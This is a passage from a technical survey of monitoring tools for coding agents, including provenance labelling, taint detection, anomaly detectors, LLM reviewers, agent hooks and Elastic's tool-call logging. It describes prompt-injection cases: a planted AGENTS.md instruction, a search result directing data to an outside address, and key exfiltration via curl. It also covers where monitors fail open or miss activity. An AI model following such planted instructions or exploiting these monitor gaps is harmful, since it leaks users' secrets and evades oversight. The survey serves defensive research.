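### AgentLoupe: labels that begin with a prompt

CamFlow can trace an upload back to the agent program, but its record normally ends there. The deployer also wants to know which request or piece of text led to the upload. AgentSight matches system calls to the model's replies by process ancestry, time and arguments, but none of these helps if the action happens an hour later in a process that the agent did not start. Cui and colleagues can follow a file from the agent to such a process, but Agent-Warden's mark shows only that an agent was involved.

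Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, present a tool that attaches a number to an interaction with the model and passes that number on to whatever the interaction affects:

1. Probes on the encryption library copy the conversation, as in AgentSight. The kernel recognises a prompt by keywords near its start and gives the thread that sent it a new label.
2. When a labelled process starts another process, the child inherits the label.
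3. When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe associates the label with the file's inode. A process that later opens or runs the file receives the label.
4. When a labelled process connects or sends a message, AgentLoupe stores the label with the socket, and a process that receives data through that socket can take it over.

AgentLoupe limits dependency explosion by giving each independent prompt a new label, even if the process already has one. It then records a link from the new label to the old one, so an investigator can still follow the connection. Two other rules prevent an older label from replacing a newer one and keep out labels from other sessions. If a rule blocks a transfer, the log still shows the transfer as a link between the two labels.

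AgentLoupe replaces a label and records the older influence only in the log. Denning's theory instead joins labels, so data derived from two sources carries both. Replacing labels keeps the groups of events small, but someone who looks only at the current label will miss part of the history.

Bao and colleagues demonstrated the tool with Claude Code in two cases. In the first, the agent created a scheduled job, and the system's scheduler ran it after the agent exited. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five interactions with the model. The label passed from the agent to the script it wrote, then to the scheduler's process when that process opened the script, and finally to the network connection the script made. An investigator could trace the connection back to the user's original request.

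The second case involved `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that coding agents read at the start of a session. One session added an instruction to the file, and a later session read it and ran a command the user had not requested. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries over five interactions, and the label on the file connected the two sessions. Without that link, the log of the second session would show an ordinary request followed by a command with no apparent cause.

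A language model then reviewed the traces and rated both as serious threats, with a confidence of 0.95 for the scheduled job and 0.90 for the instruction file. These reviews reconstructed what had already happened. For the instruction file, however, AgentLoupe had the link as soon as the later session opened the file, before the command ran. A faster check at that point could have warned the user, although Bao and colleagues did not test one.

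The slowdown caused by AgentLoupe was also measured on three tasks, using the mean of five runs for each set-up, and AgentSight was run on the same machine.

| Task | No monitor | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing labels on | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 167.14 s | 174.70 s (4.5%) | 169.97 s (1.7%) | 174.65 s (4.5%) |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | 102.90 s (2.5%) | 103.49 s (3.1%) | 108.40 s (8.0%) |
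| Compiling | 23.00 s | 23.40 s (1.7%) | 22.97 s (−0.1%) | 24.78 s (7.7%) |

AgentSight's average here is 2.9%, the same as in its developers' own test, but the figures for individual tasks differ. AgentLoupe's average is 6.7%. Compilation is again the most informative task, with passing the labels on adding about 1.8 seconds to the original 23 seconds. Bao and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied either.

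The more important gap is that Bao and colleagues did not measure how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or misses a real link. They acknowledge this and call for tests in which the true chain is known. Like AgentSight's test, theirs gives no false-alarm rate for the reviewing model. Their claim that AgentSight would miss both cases is quite convincing given AgentSight's design, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

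*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no benchmark that tests a complete provenance chain. It also distinguishes influence from support, because a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. Likewise, a chain that ends at a user's prompt doesn't prove that the user asked for the result.

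*Agent libOS* avoids some of the guessing by running the agent inside its own software, which records explicit links from a model call to the tools and resources it used and reports which evidence is missing. But it does not trace the rest of the machine, so its record could still miss an independent scheduler.

### Checking the labels before data leaves

A provenance record can support early detection if the system checks it before each send. In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (Bates, Tian and colleagues, 2015), the paper on LPM, a file transfer program searches the provenance graph backwards before sending a file and refuses to send it if it came from a sensitive source. The search took 21 milliseconds on a graph with 6.8 million edges, and larger graphs took longer.

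Labels make the check much faster because the system traces data as events happen. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes CamQuery, a tool that extends CamFlow. In the paper's example, the administrator labels certain files as confidential. CamQuery passes the label along each read, write and process start, and checks for it when data reaches a socket. The time this takes doesn't depend on the size of the graph. Compiling the Linux kernel took 402 seconds without CamQuery, 411 seconds with recording alone and 417 seconds with the label check as well.

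CamQuery's kernel version runs inside security-module hooks, so it can block a send. The same check in an ordinary program can only report the send, because the kernel does not wait for that program to run. AgentLoupe relies on kprobes, so it would need security-module hooks like ActPlane's to block anything. Cui and colleagues also leave blocking to future work.

In the `.env` example, the deployer would label `.env` as secret. The agent program receives the label when it reads the file, and the shell and `curl` inherit it. When `curl` tries to connect, the kernel finds the label and refuses. The check also works if a test script opens `.env` without the agent detecting it. The label still protects the key after the session ends, when the earlier rule would have reopened the proxy. For example, a scheduled job that reads a copy of the key the next day would still carry the label.

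The agent program now has the label too, so under a strict rule the kernel would refuse its next request to the model provider and the agent would stop working. The deployer has to exempt the provider, and probably the storage service the key belongs to. These exemptions bring back the problem of permitted destinations, and over-tainting would still block the agent's other uploads.

AgentLoupe gives the agent a new label for each prompt, which could let a secret through. If the developer sends a second request in the same conversation, the agent gets a new label, but the secret remains in the conversation history. A check would therefore have to follow the recorded links to earlier labels, and it would then stop many of the harmless uploads that the new label was supposed to separate from earlier prompts.

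Labels that expire involve a similar compromise. *Marlin* (2024) describes a detection system that removes labels after a set time or number of steps so that they don't spread across the whole machine, and AgentLoupe also lets users set a time limit. A half-hour limit would keep the graph small, but a job that first runs an hour after the agent wrote it would have no label when it was checked.

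## Controlled tests of leak detection

AgentSight and AgentLoupe were each demonstrated on only one or two attacks. In a controlled test, researchers run a detector on many sessions where they already know what happened, and count its mistakes.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of real leaks that raise an alarm. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

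Precision and F1 also depend on how common leaks are in the test. Suppose a detector catches 95% of leaks and flags 5% of harmless sessions. If half of the sessions contain a leak, its precision is 95%. If one session in a thousand does, its precision is about 2%, because the false alarms outnumber the correct ones by about 50 to 1. Leaks are much more common in most test sets than in a deployer's real sessions, so the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that raise an alarm, is usually more informative for a deployer than precision or F1.

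A useful test needs known leaks, harmless work that resembles what the deployer's agents do, and a record of when each alarm came. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), which describes a detector for leaks through an agent's memory, shows what can happen without realistic harmless work. The researchers first measured the detector's false alarms on sessions in which an attack had failed, and then on ordinary work with 13 models. In three of four settings, it flagged between 52.2% and 57.6% of the harmless sessions, and in the fourth it flagged none. In effect, it raised an alarm whenever an agent recalled something and then sent something, as an agent does when it looks up a deadline and emails it to the team.

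### How NeuroTaint looks for a leak

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector, NeuroTaint, and a benchmark for testing it, TaintBench. NeuroTaint does taint analysis. It marks data from sources, such as web searches and incoming emails, and checks whether that data reaches sinks, such as sending an email or running code. A policy file lists the sources and sinks.

NeuroTaint records the agent's tool calls in a provenance graph. For each call to a sink, it finds the sources that could have reached the call and compares them with the call's arguments, starting with the cheapest check:

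1. Exact copying. NeuroTaint adds a random marker to the source's text and searches for the marker in the arguments.
2. Partial copying. It measures how much of the shorter text also appears in the longer one, and reports a flow if the overlap is at least 15%.
3. Paraphrase. A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. NeuroTaint reports a flow if the similarity between the two lists is at least 0.60, where 1 is the maximum. For text from memory, the threshold is 0.85.
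4. Paraphrase of a fragment. A short planted instruction barely affects the overall meaning of a long web page, so NeuroTaint also splits the page into pieces and compares each piece.
5. Influence on the choice of action. If the other checks find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, it reports a flow.

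The last check is needed because a prompt injection can cause an upload without appearing in it. In one TaintBench scenario, a planted search result contains an instruction to submit everything the agent collects to an outside address before running any code. The agent then sends its research to that address. The upload needn't contain any of the planted text, but without that text the agent would have run the code as usual. If a coding agent followed a web page's instruction to upload `.env`, the upload would likewise contain the key but not the instruction. This check provides weaker evidence than rerunning the agent, because the model only predicts what the agent would have done.

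NeuroTaint can also follow data across sessions. When an agent stores text in its memory, NeuroTaint saves the source's label with the text and restores the label when a later session retrieves the text. In one scenario, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint doesn't raise an alarm when the agent retrieves the forecast, but runs its checks when the agent writes the report.

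### The scores on TaintBench

TaintBench contains 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from a source reaches a sink or influences the agent's decision to use the sink. The other half are harmless, although many also contain both a source and a sink. Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, and counted an alarm if the detector raised it in at least three runs. They compared NeuroTaint with Fides, Microsoft's label-tracking planner.

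| | NeuroTaint | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Flows found, of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, of 200 harmless scenarios | 16 | 106 |

Fides's F1 score is lower than the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every scenario (precision 0.5, recall 1). One reason is that Fides raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 missed flows. The complete lack of alarms looks more like a fault in how Fides connects to those frameworks than a limit of its design. Without those four frameworks, its F1 would be about 0.58.

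The larger problem is that the comparison tests how well Fides classifies past flows, although Fides was designed to prevent flows. It is supposed to refuse a risky action once the agent has read untrusted text, even if the text did not influence the action. TaintBench counts such a refusal as a false alarm, and 94 of Fides's 106 false alarms came from scenarios of this kind. The comparison does show that a path from a source to a sink is poor evidence of a leak, but not that NeuroTaint would protect a deployer better than Fides.

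The difference between the two is largest for flows through memory or another agent.

| Kind of flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Through memory or another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Fragments of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
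| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 |

### Why a deployer should expect lower scores

Fourteen of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms occurred in scenarios where the agent's output was about the same topic as the source but wasn't derived from it. NeuroTaint flagged every scenario of this type. The other 186 harmless scenarios produced two false alarms. The same-topic errors are a bad sign for coding, where nearly everything an agent reads and writes during a task concerns the same program. A harmless bug report could easily resemble a web page the agent had read about the same error.

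The thresholds may also have made the false-alarm count too low. Cai and colleagues write that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60. If this refers to the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint was less sensitive where any alarm would have been false. A deployer can't adjust the threshold this way without knowing beforehand which sessions are harmless.

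Cai and colleagues also built the benchmark themselves. They distinguished several kinds of flow, gave NeuroTaint a method for each, and wrote scenarios to represent them. Two of the researchers reviewed all the scenarios and fixed the labels before comparing the detectors, so they could not adjust the labels to improve the scores. But the scenarios reflect the same ideas about leaks as the detector, so a test on somebody else's scenarios would be more convincing.

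NeuroTaint needs the model's intermediate reasoning as well as the tool calls, and model providers don't always give customers the full reasoning. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes an anomaly detector for agents that uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. Both methods would miss a test script opening `.env`, as would any log of tool calls.

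NeuroTaint also runs its analysis after the agent has finished, so it detects leaks too late to stop them. The analysis takes an average of 0.25 seconds per execution unit, and a query about influence uses an average of 457 tokens. That is probably fast enough for a hook to run the checks before each send, at least if the agent rarely uses a sink, but Cai and colleagues did not test this use.

### InjecAgent and ToolEmu

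NeuroTaint's advantage almost disappears on two benchmarks built by other researchers. InjecAgent tests prompt injections against tool-using agents, with about 1,170 cases in its basic version and 1,200 in a version with stronger attacks. ToolEmu tests agents with tools simulated by a language model. Cai and colleagues used 79 of its cases that resemble prompt injection.

| Benchmark | NeuroTaint: precision, recall, F1 | Fides: precision, recall, F1 |
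|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, basic | 1.000, 0.989, 0.994 | 1.000, 0.985, 0.993 |
| InjecAgent, stronger attacks | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.997, 0.999 |
| ToolEmu, 79 cases | 0.623, 0.974, 0.760 | 0.623, 0.974, 0.760 |

These benchmarks label unsafe actions, not flows of data. If a detector correctly finds that a source influenced a harmless action, its alert still counts as a false alarm. Fides flagged more than half of the harmless scenarios in TaintBench, so its perfect precision on InjecAgent suggests that InjecAgent contains few harmless cases that could cause a false alarm. The near-perfect scores show that both detectors recognise injections, but provide little evidence about whether they can distinguish a leak from ordinary work.

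The scores also depend on which model the agent uses. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall on TaintBench fell from 0.935 to 0.547. Much of the drop probably came from the model refusing to carry out the attacks. TaintBench labels each scenario by what should happen in it, so if the agent refuses and no data flows, the lack of an alarm still counts as a miss.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

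An anomaly detector learns from records of normal activity and flags whatever differs from them. It can work from system calls alone, without the agent's conversation. Researchers have built many such detectors using provenance graphs, mainly to find intruders on ordinary computers, and often report nearly perfect results.

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight of these detectors and tested them under the same conditions. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, they conclude that the systems "are not viable for practical deployment". Some had been trained on the test data, and results varied greatly between runs with identical settings. The designs were also poorly suited to real-time use because they would have to rerun a large model after each new event.

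Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that earlier tests also scored detectors too generously. Those tests counted thousands of files and processes near an attack as malicious, so a detector could get credit for flagging harmless ones. A manual check found only 41 to 123 malicious items in each dataset.

Bilot and colleagues also built a much simpler detector, Velox. For each event, a small neural network tries to predict the type of system call from the file paths, command lines or network addresses involved. Velox flags the events it predicts badly. It did as well as the best of the complex detectors while using far less time and memory. Bilot and Pasquier suspect that it did so well partly because the datasets contain artificial background activity and conspicuous attacks.

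Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested an even simpler detector. It listed the names and paths of all programs that ran during training and flagged any process whose program wasn't on the list. At the thresholds they had set in advance, this detector had the highest F1 on all four of their main datasets, but its scores ranged from only 0.006 to 0.273.

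These scores measure how many of an attack's processes a detector finds, so a detector can notice an attack and still score very low. On one dataset, 88% of the processes that Velox flagged were malicious, but its F1 was 0.007 because it missed nearly all the malicious processes. One correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation, but the investigator would still have to find nearly all the other malicious processes.

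A list of known programs would work poorly for coding agents. It would miss the upload in the `.env` example if a developer had used `curl` on that machine before, and it would flag many legitimate temporary scripts, like those in Slipper's test.

Detectors do worse on real company data. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on records from customers of two security services. One test involved an intruder who was already stealing information when the company began recording. Four of the detectors ranked malicious items above harmless ones about as often as guessing would. The fifth, Nodlink, found 95% of the malicious processes, but in one day of logs it raised about 1,540 false alarms and 11 correct ones.

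On another computer, where the user's activity changed every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items. Xiao and colleagues found three causes of these false alarms: activities that were rare in the training data, activities that were new, and familiar activities with new file names, arguments or addresses. Coding agents constantly produce all three. Xiao and colleagues reduced Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10%, and analysts' work by two thirds, by grouping similar processes and treating frequent ones as harmless.

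Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested detectors on agents. Their attacks changed an agent's memory, instructions or settings rather than stealing data, but the false alarms are still relevant. They used 176 harmless runs for training and 60 others, including 15 coding tasks, for testing. The tools included AIDE, which compares files before and after a run, Falco, which applies fixed rules to system calls, and STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of six calls. The detectors that covered a broad range of attacks also flagged a substantial part of the legitimate activity, while the more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. The records were complete, but detection was difficult because harmful and legitimate writes can look identical at the operating-system level, as can harmful and legitimate reads of `.env`.

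Anomaly detection works better when the leak is large and the normal pattern is regular. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports tests with a limit on the number of alerts. A baseline for each user, table and hour of the day found 29 of 39 bulk database reads that appeared in only one audit log, without adding false alarms. Other methods missed such reads. Without the hour, the baseline raised alerts on nightly backups. This method would miss the theft of a single key, as would a limit on outbound volume.

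### Language models as reviewers

A language model that reviews an agent's trace can also judge whether an action makes sense for the task. *AgentCIScope* (2026) compares a model reviewer's judgements with people's. On 50 tasks, the two agreed 92% of the time about whether the agent had leaked anything, although with so few tasks the true rate could be from about 81% to 97%. On 157 pieces of private information, they agreed 95.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this agreement largely to clear written rules about what the agent could share in each task, and to the reviewer pointing to the leaked text. A deployer would seldom have such detailed rules for an ordinary programming request.

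*AgentLeak* (2026) combines pattern matching with a model reviewer to judge 1,000 labelled scenarios. Its false positives include internal ticket numbers formatted like American social security numbers. Code and test data contain many strings that look sensitive, so a reviewer of coding agents would probably face this problem often.

Cai and colleagues also used models to check NeuroTaint's 203 alarms, of which 187 were correct and 16 false. Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed 179 of the correct alarms and dismissed all the false ones, which gives an F1 of 0.945 over the whole benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini also dismissed every false alarm but confirmed only 126 correct ones. Using a detector that is inexpensive to run to select cases for a more capable reviewer seems sensible. However, the reviewer's prompt included an instruction to answer "safe" for cases of "topical overlap", the benchmark's name for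 the scenarios that had caused most of the false alarms. Without that hint, a reviewer might have dismissed fewer false alarms.

A reviewer that acts before a tool call needs enough context to recognise a leak, but more context makes each review more expensive. *ScopeJudge* (2026) studies this trade-off with recorded runs of security-testing agents. The cheapest option is to give the reviewer only the rules and the proposed call, and the most expensive is to include the entire transcript. A compromise is to summarise the results of earlier tool calls. In the `.env` example, a reviewer that received only the `curl` command would not know that the agent had just read a key, and a summary would help only if it mentioned that file.

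### Tests on coding work

The most relevant recent test for deployers of coding agents is of Tether, a monitor from Google DeepMind (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026). Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and traces the command's system calls while a proxy holds any network requests. It then translates the calls into actions such as "copy" and "upload" and checks them against a policy. If every action passes, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

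In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub, copies a confidential list of servers into the report, and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second because copying the list into the report gave the report the list's label. Tether also labels anything the agent writes after reading a secret file, so it has some of the over-tainting described for other label-tracking systems.

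Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two benchmarks that combine ordinary software tasks with harmful side tasks.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 218 | 100% | 2.3% |
| LinuxArena | 145 | 1,372 | 100% | 5.0% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the agent used something that Tether does not trace, such as a database or a background service, although Tether can block such access. They also exclude attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. Sistla and colleagues used the same policy for every task but supplied labels for each task's sensitive files, so the results depend on correct labels, as in the tests of Fides.

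Even with those limits, this is strong evidence for early detection. Tether makes its decision before any data leaves, and the harmless runs are real programming tasks, with enough of them to give a meaningful false-positive rate.

Tether's false-positive rates are per run, whereas Joos and Pradel counted blocked tool calls for AgentBouncer, so the figures aren't directly comparable. For example, if a monitor wrongly flags 1% of commands and its mistakes are independent, a run of 50 commands has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

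*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) measures how early an alarm comes, though the alarm predicts failed tasks, not leaks. Its monitor follows an agent's actions step by step and raises an alarm if, for example, the agent stays in the same state for five steps. On runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, the monitor had a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%, and the alarm came on average 32% of the way through the run. Most of the runs failed, so these figures look good even though a flagged run was only 1.02 times as likely to fail as a run picked at random. With a much stricter threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of the failures.

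The percentage of a run completed before the alarm is also the wrong measure for leak detection. An alarm 32% of the way through a run is early if the agent uploads the file in its last step, but too late if the agent has already uploaded it. A test should record when the agent reads the file, when the alarm is raised and when the file is sent, and report how many alarms came before the file was sent.

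*PrivacyPeek* (2026) provides part of what such a test would need. It checks each tool result for private data that the task didn't require, whether or not the agent later reveals it. Its cases include an agent opening an unrelated file with an innocent name, or retrieving records from outside the period the user asked about. It compares agents only on tasks they completed, because an agent that refused every task would otherwise get a perfect score. PrivacyPeek evaluates agents, not detectors, but researchers could run a detector on the same cases and measure its delay from the labelled reads.

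## Logs from the agent's own hooks in company use

Several of those detectors need a log of the agent's tool calls, and a company can get one from hooks. Claude Code, Cursor and some other agents offer hooks, which require neither kernel probes nor a proxy. The agent program runs the hook itself, so the hook can report a tool call before the agent has read a file or sent anything.

### From the event to the answer

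Claude Code's main event for this purpose is `PreToolUse`, which occurs before each tool call. Suppose a company has registered a script for it and the model asks to run `curl`. Anthropic's documentation describes roughly these steps:

1. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, a filter in the company's settings. The matcher `Bash` selects shell commands.
2. Claude Code starts the script and passes it the details of the call as JSON, a structured text format. They include the full command and an identifier for the call.
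3. The script writes the details to a log, checks them against rules, or does both.
4. The script finishes with an exit code. Code 2 blocks the call. With code 0, Claude Code looks for a decision in the script's output: `allow`, `deny` or `ask`.
5. If the script denied the call, Claude Code doesn't run it and gives the model the reason. If the script printed no decision, the usual permission settings apply, and the user may still get a prompt.

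Cursor has separate hook events for shell commands, file reads and MCP tools, so the collector in Endor Labs' *Introducing agent governance using hooks to bring visibility to AI coding agents* needs thirteen entries for Cursor and six for Claude Code. Cursor's hook scripts also return `allow`, `deny` or `ask`, but Cursor's *Hooks* warns that Cursor does not enforce `ask` for its general event before tool calls. A reply in the forum thread *beforeShellExecution returns permission* describes the same fault in shell commands as a known bug and recommends `deny` instead. Deployers who rely on `ask` should test it first, because a command meant to wait for approval may run without it.

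Cursor must already have opened a file when its `beforeReadFile` event fires, because the event passes the file's full contents to the hook script. The script still runs before the model receives the text, and it can search that text for secrets. A kernel recorder would log the file as opened even if the script refused the read.

Hooks can also run after a tool call. In Claude Code, such a hook can replace the result before the model receives it. If a test unexpectedly prints a key, the hook could remove it before it reaches the model provider. In Cursor, hooks can replace only the results of MCP tools.

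### When the script itself fails

By default, both programs fail open, meaning they carry out the action if the script crashes, takes too long or prints invalid JSON. They also carry it out if the script ends with exit code 1, the conventional code for an error, so a script that detects a forbidden read but exits with 1 doesn't block it. If the path to the script is mistyped in the settings, the script never starts and every call goes through.

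Cursor's `failClosed` option and Claude Code's `onFailure: "block"` option block the action instead. Failing open is reasonable for a hook that only records, because the worst result is a missing log entry. A hook meant to protect `.env` should fail closed, but then a broken script stops people's work. Most Claude Code hooks that run a script time out after ten minutes by default, so a stalled check could hold up the agent for that long and then let the call through.

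### Three records of one session

Besides hooks, Claude Code can export tool calls through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending measurements and logs to a monitoring system. Anthropic describes a `tool_decision` event, which records whether a call was allowed and whether the settings, a hook or the user decided. When the tool finishes, a `tool_result` event records how long it ran and the size of its output. By default, neither event includes the command or the file path, so a deployer who wants to see when the agent accesses a file such as `.env` has to turn on more detailed logging.

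Claude Code can also combine the events into a trace, though this feature is still in beta. Each user prompt is the root of a tree, and the model requests and tool calls it caused are the branches. An investigator can follow a `curl` command back to the prompt without guessing from timestamps, as long as the agent program ran the command itself.

Since August 2026, some customers have had a record from the model provider as well. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that transcripts of Claude Code sessions were available in beta to companies on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic records each conversation on its own servers as requests arrive, according to its *Retrieve session transcripts*. The customer installs nothing on the laptop, and the laptop's user cannot edit the record.

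| | Hook | OpenTelemetry events | Provider's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the record | The deployer's script | The agent program | The provider's servers |
| Time of the record | Before or after the call | After the decision and after the call | Typically minutes later |
| Can it stop the call? | Yes | No | No |
| Text of a file the agent reads | Available to the script | Off by default | Included, up to a size limit |
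| A test script that opens `.env` | The test command, and its output if the hook runs after the call | The test command, with details turned on | The test command and its output |

The transcripts arrive too late to stop a leak as fast as the one in Adversa's test, but they are good evidence of what the provider received. Anthropic does not mask credentials in them, so they also contain any key the agent read, and it keeps them for six years by default. A company that uses this service would be wise to replace any key that appears in a transcript.

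The transcripts leave out the model's thinking, Claude Code's cloud sessions, and sessions that run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), an article from the viewpoint of the security company Token Security, adds that the transcripts do not cover local hooks, local configuration or other companies' models. Token Security sells software to fill that gap, but the point is correct. A company whose developers also use Cursor with other models needs records from their laptops.

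### Elastic's recorder

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* (2026) describes such a record in unusual detail. Elastic's security team wrote a script of about 280 lines and registered it to run on 13 types of Cursor event. The script adds one line per event to a file on the laptop, and software already on Elastic's machines copies the lines to a central database. In the two months after the rollout in May, the database received over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

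The 13 million figure is a count of events, and a single shell command can produce three of them: one before it runs, one afterwards, and one for the successful tool call. The agents therefore took considerably fewer than 13 million actions.

File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the team. The log also showed more than 300 MCP servers, 86% with only one or two users. Each of these servers can receive data from a conversation. Before the rollout, Elastic's list contained only the servers that people had remembered to mention. With so many rarely used tools, a company would find it hard to write a central list of allowed network destinations.

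Each log entry contains the time, user, machine, model, session, event type and tool name, plus the command, file path and MCP server where they apply. Elastic left out file contents, prompts and the model's responses so it could tell its engineers that nobody was reading their code or conversations. It also hid the new fields from most of its security staff and, before the rollout began, published a page explaining what it collected, though workplace law may require more than these steps. According to Elastic, employees asked about edge cases but did not object to the idea of logging.

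Keeping content out of the log takes care because Cursor passes it to the script. Elastic's script also saves an abridged copy of everything Cursor sends, which let the team capture new fields as soon as Cursor added them. If Cursor added a field containing file text, that text could end up in the log too unless the script removed it. Commands can also contain secrets, such as a key that an agent types directly into a `curl` command.

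### Why Elastic chose not to block

Elastic's script approves every action. The team wanted to see what agents did without interrupting anyone, and expected developers to uninstall a tool that slowed them down. But Cursor's event for file reads makes the agent wait for an answer, even if the deployer only wants to log the read. The script therefore prints `allow` before it does anything else, so a full disk or a fault in the logging code cannot hold up the agent.

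In this order, the script has already returned its response, so it could not stop a read even if it recognised the read as dangerous. The record can still support early detection, but only if a program that controls the proxy receives each entry within seconds.

A recorder that always returns `allow` could also weaken other controls. Cursor runs every matching hook, and if their decisions conflict, a company-wide hook takes precedence over a project's own. The company's recorder might therefore override a project hook that denies reads of `.env`. However, ragnoroct reports in *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks* that only `deny` has any real effect in Cursor. A deployer who wants both kinds of hook should test them together. Claude Code avoids the problem because a recorder there can finish without printing a decision.

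The rollout also showed that hooks can fail unnoticed. Cursor splits the script's path at spaces, so a script in macOS's `Application Support` folder never ran. Elastic found that Cursor read the new settings only when it restarted. The deployment tool reported success on every machine, but no events arrived until the team began prompting people to restart. Cursor's documentation now describes automatic reloading, but still suggests a restart if hooks don't load. A deployer should count a machine as covered only after its first event reaches the database.

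### Alerts at 217,000 events a day

Elastic doesn't report how many false alarms its rules produce, but a rough calculation shows how low the rate would need to be. Thirteen million events in 60 days is about 217,000 a day, so a rule that checked every event and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce about 217 false alarms a day. The table assumes an analyst needs ten minutes for each.

| False alarms per event checked | False alarms per day | Analysts' time per day |
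|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,170 | 362 hours |
| 0.1% | 217 | 36 hours |
| 0.01% | 22 | 3.6 hours |
| 0.001% | 2 | 22 minutes |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the company would need four or five full-time analysts, working every day, just to dismiss false alarms. If one real leak occurred each month, they would dismiss about 6,500 false alarms for every leak they found. But 217 alarms a day, spread over nearly 900 users, is about one per person every four days. Developers could probably tolerate that many questions about their own sessions, and they know better than an analyst what the agent was supposed to do, but they may approve a bad request out of habit.

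Checking only reads of files that usually hold credentials, such as `.env` files and private keys, would reduce the number, but agents routinely read `.env` files because projects keep their connection settings there. In Elastic's example, a machine normally has about four such reads a day. At that rate, alerting on every read across all 1,100 machines would produce 4,400 alerts a day, nearly all about ordinary work.

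Elastic recommends comparing each machine with its own history. If a machine usually has four credential reads a day, twenty in one hour from outside the project's folder deserve attention. The location matters because agents read in bursts during normal work. An agent updating a project with twenty small services might open twenty `.env` files within a minute, all inside the project's folder. Cursor includes the project folder's path in each event, so the deployer can check whether a read was outside it without asking the developer.

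Elastic first searched for any path containing the word "credentials", which matched project plans and other harmless files. It now requires the file itself to be named "credentials".

This rule is good at finding an agent collecting credentials from all over a laptop. It would miss the leak in the `.env` example, where the agent read one file, once, inside the project. It also alerts only at the twentieth file, when the agent has already read nineteen others and their contents may be with the model provider or elsewhere.

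A single read is better used to trigger the proxy's restriction from the `.env` example. Reviewers would need to check only the sessions that then tried to reach an address outside the short list, instead of all 4,400 reads. There should be far fewer of those sessions, although Elastic did not test this approach.

### Prempti: Falco's rules before the call

In May 2026, Falco's developers introduced Prempti, an experimental tool that uses hooks to block a coding agent's actions. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, Prempti applies Falco's rules to tool calls instead of system calls. Before each call runs, a hook sends it to a local Falco process, which returns allow, deny or ask to the agent. Falco's *Introducing Prempti* notes that the tool needs no administrator rights, so a developer can use it where kernel probes are impossible.

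Prempti's default rules deny access to `.env` files, SSH keys and cloud credentials, and prompt the user about files outside the project's folder. Other rules check for attempts to turn off the agent's sandbox, upload data or install new hooks. In the `.env` example, Prempti would refuse the call to read the file, so the signal would come as early as possible. Prempti also gives the agent an explanation, and the tests of ActPlane suggest that this makes the agent more likely to comply.

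Elastic's experience suggests that the rule on `.env` would disrupt work for many teams. On a machine with four legitimate credential reads a day, mostly of `.env` files, the rule would interrupt the agent several times a day. CNCF recommends starting in a monitoring mode that records decisions without enforcing them, then adjusting the rules. Blocking is the default, so the user has to turn monitoring mode on.

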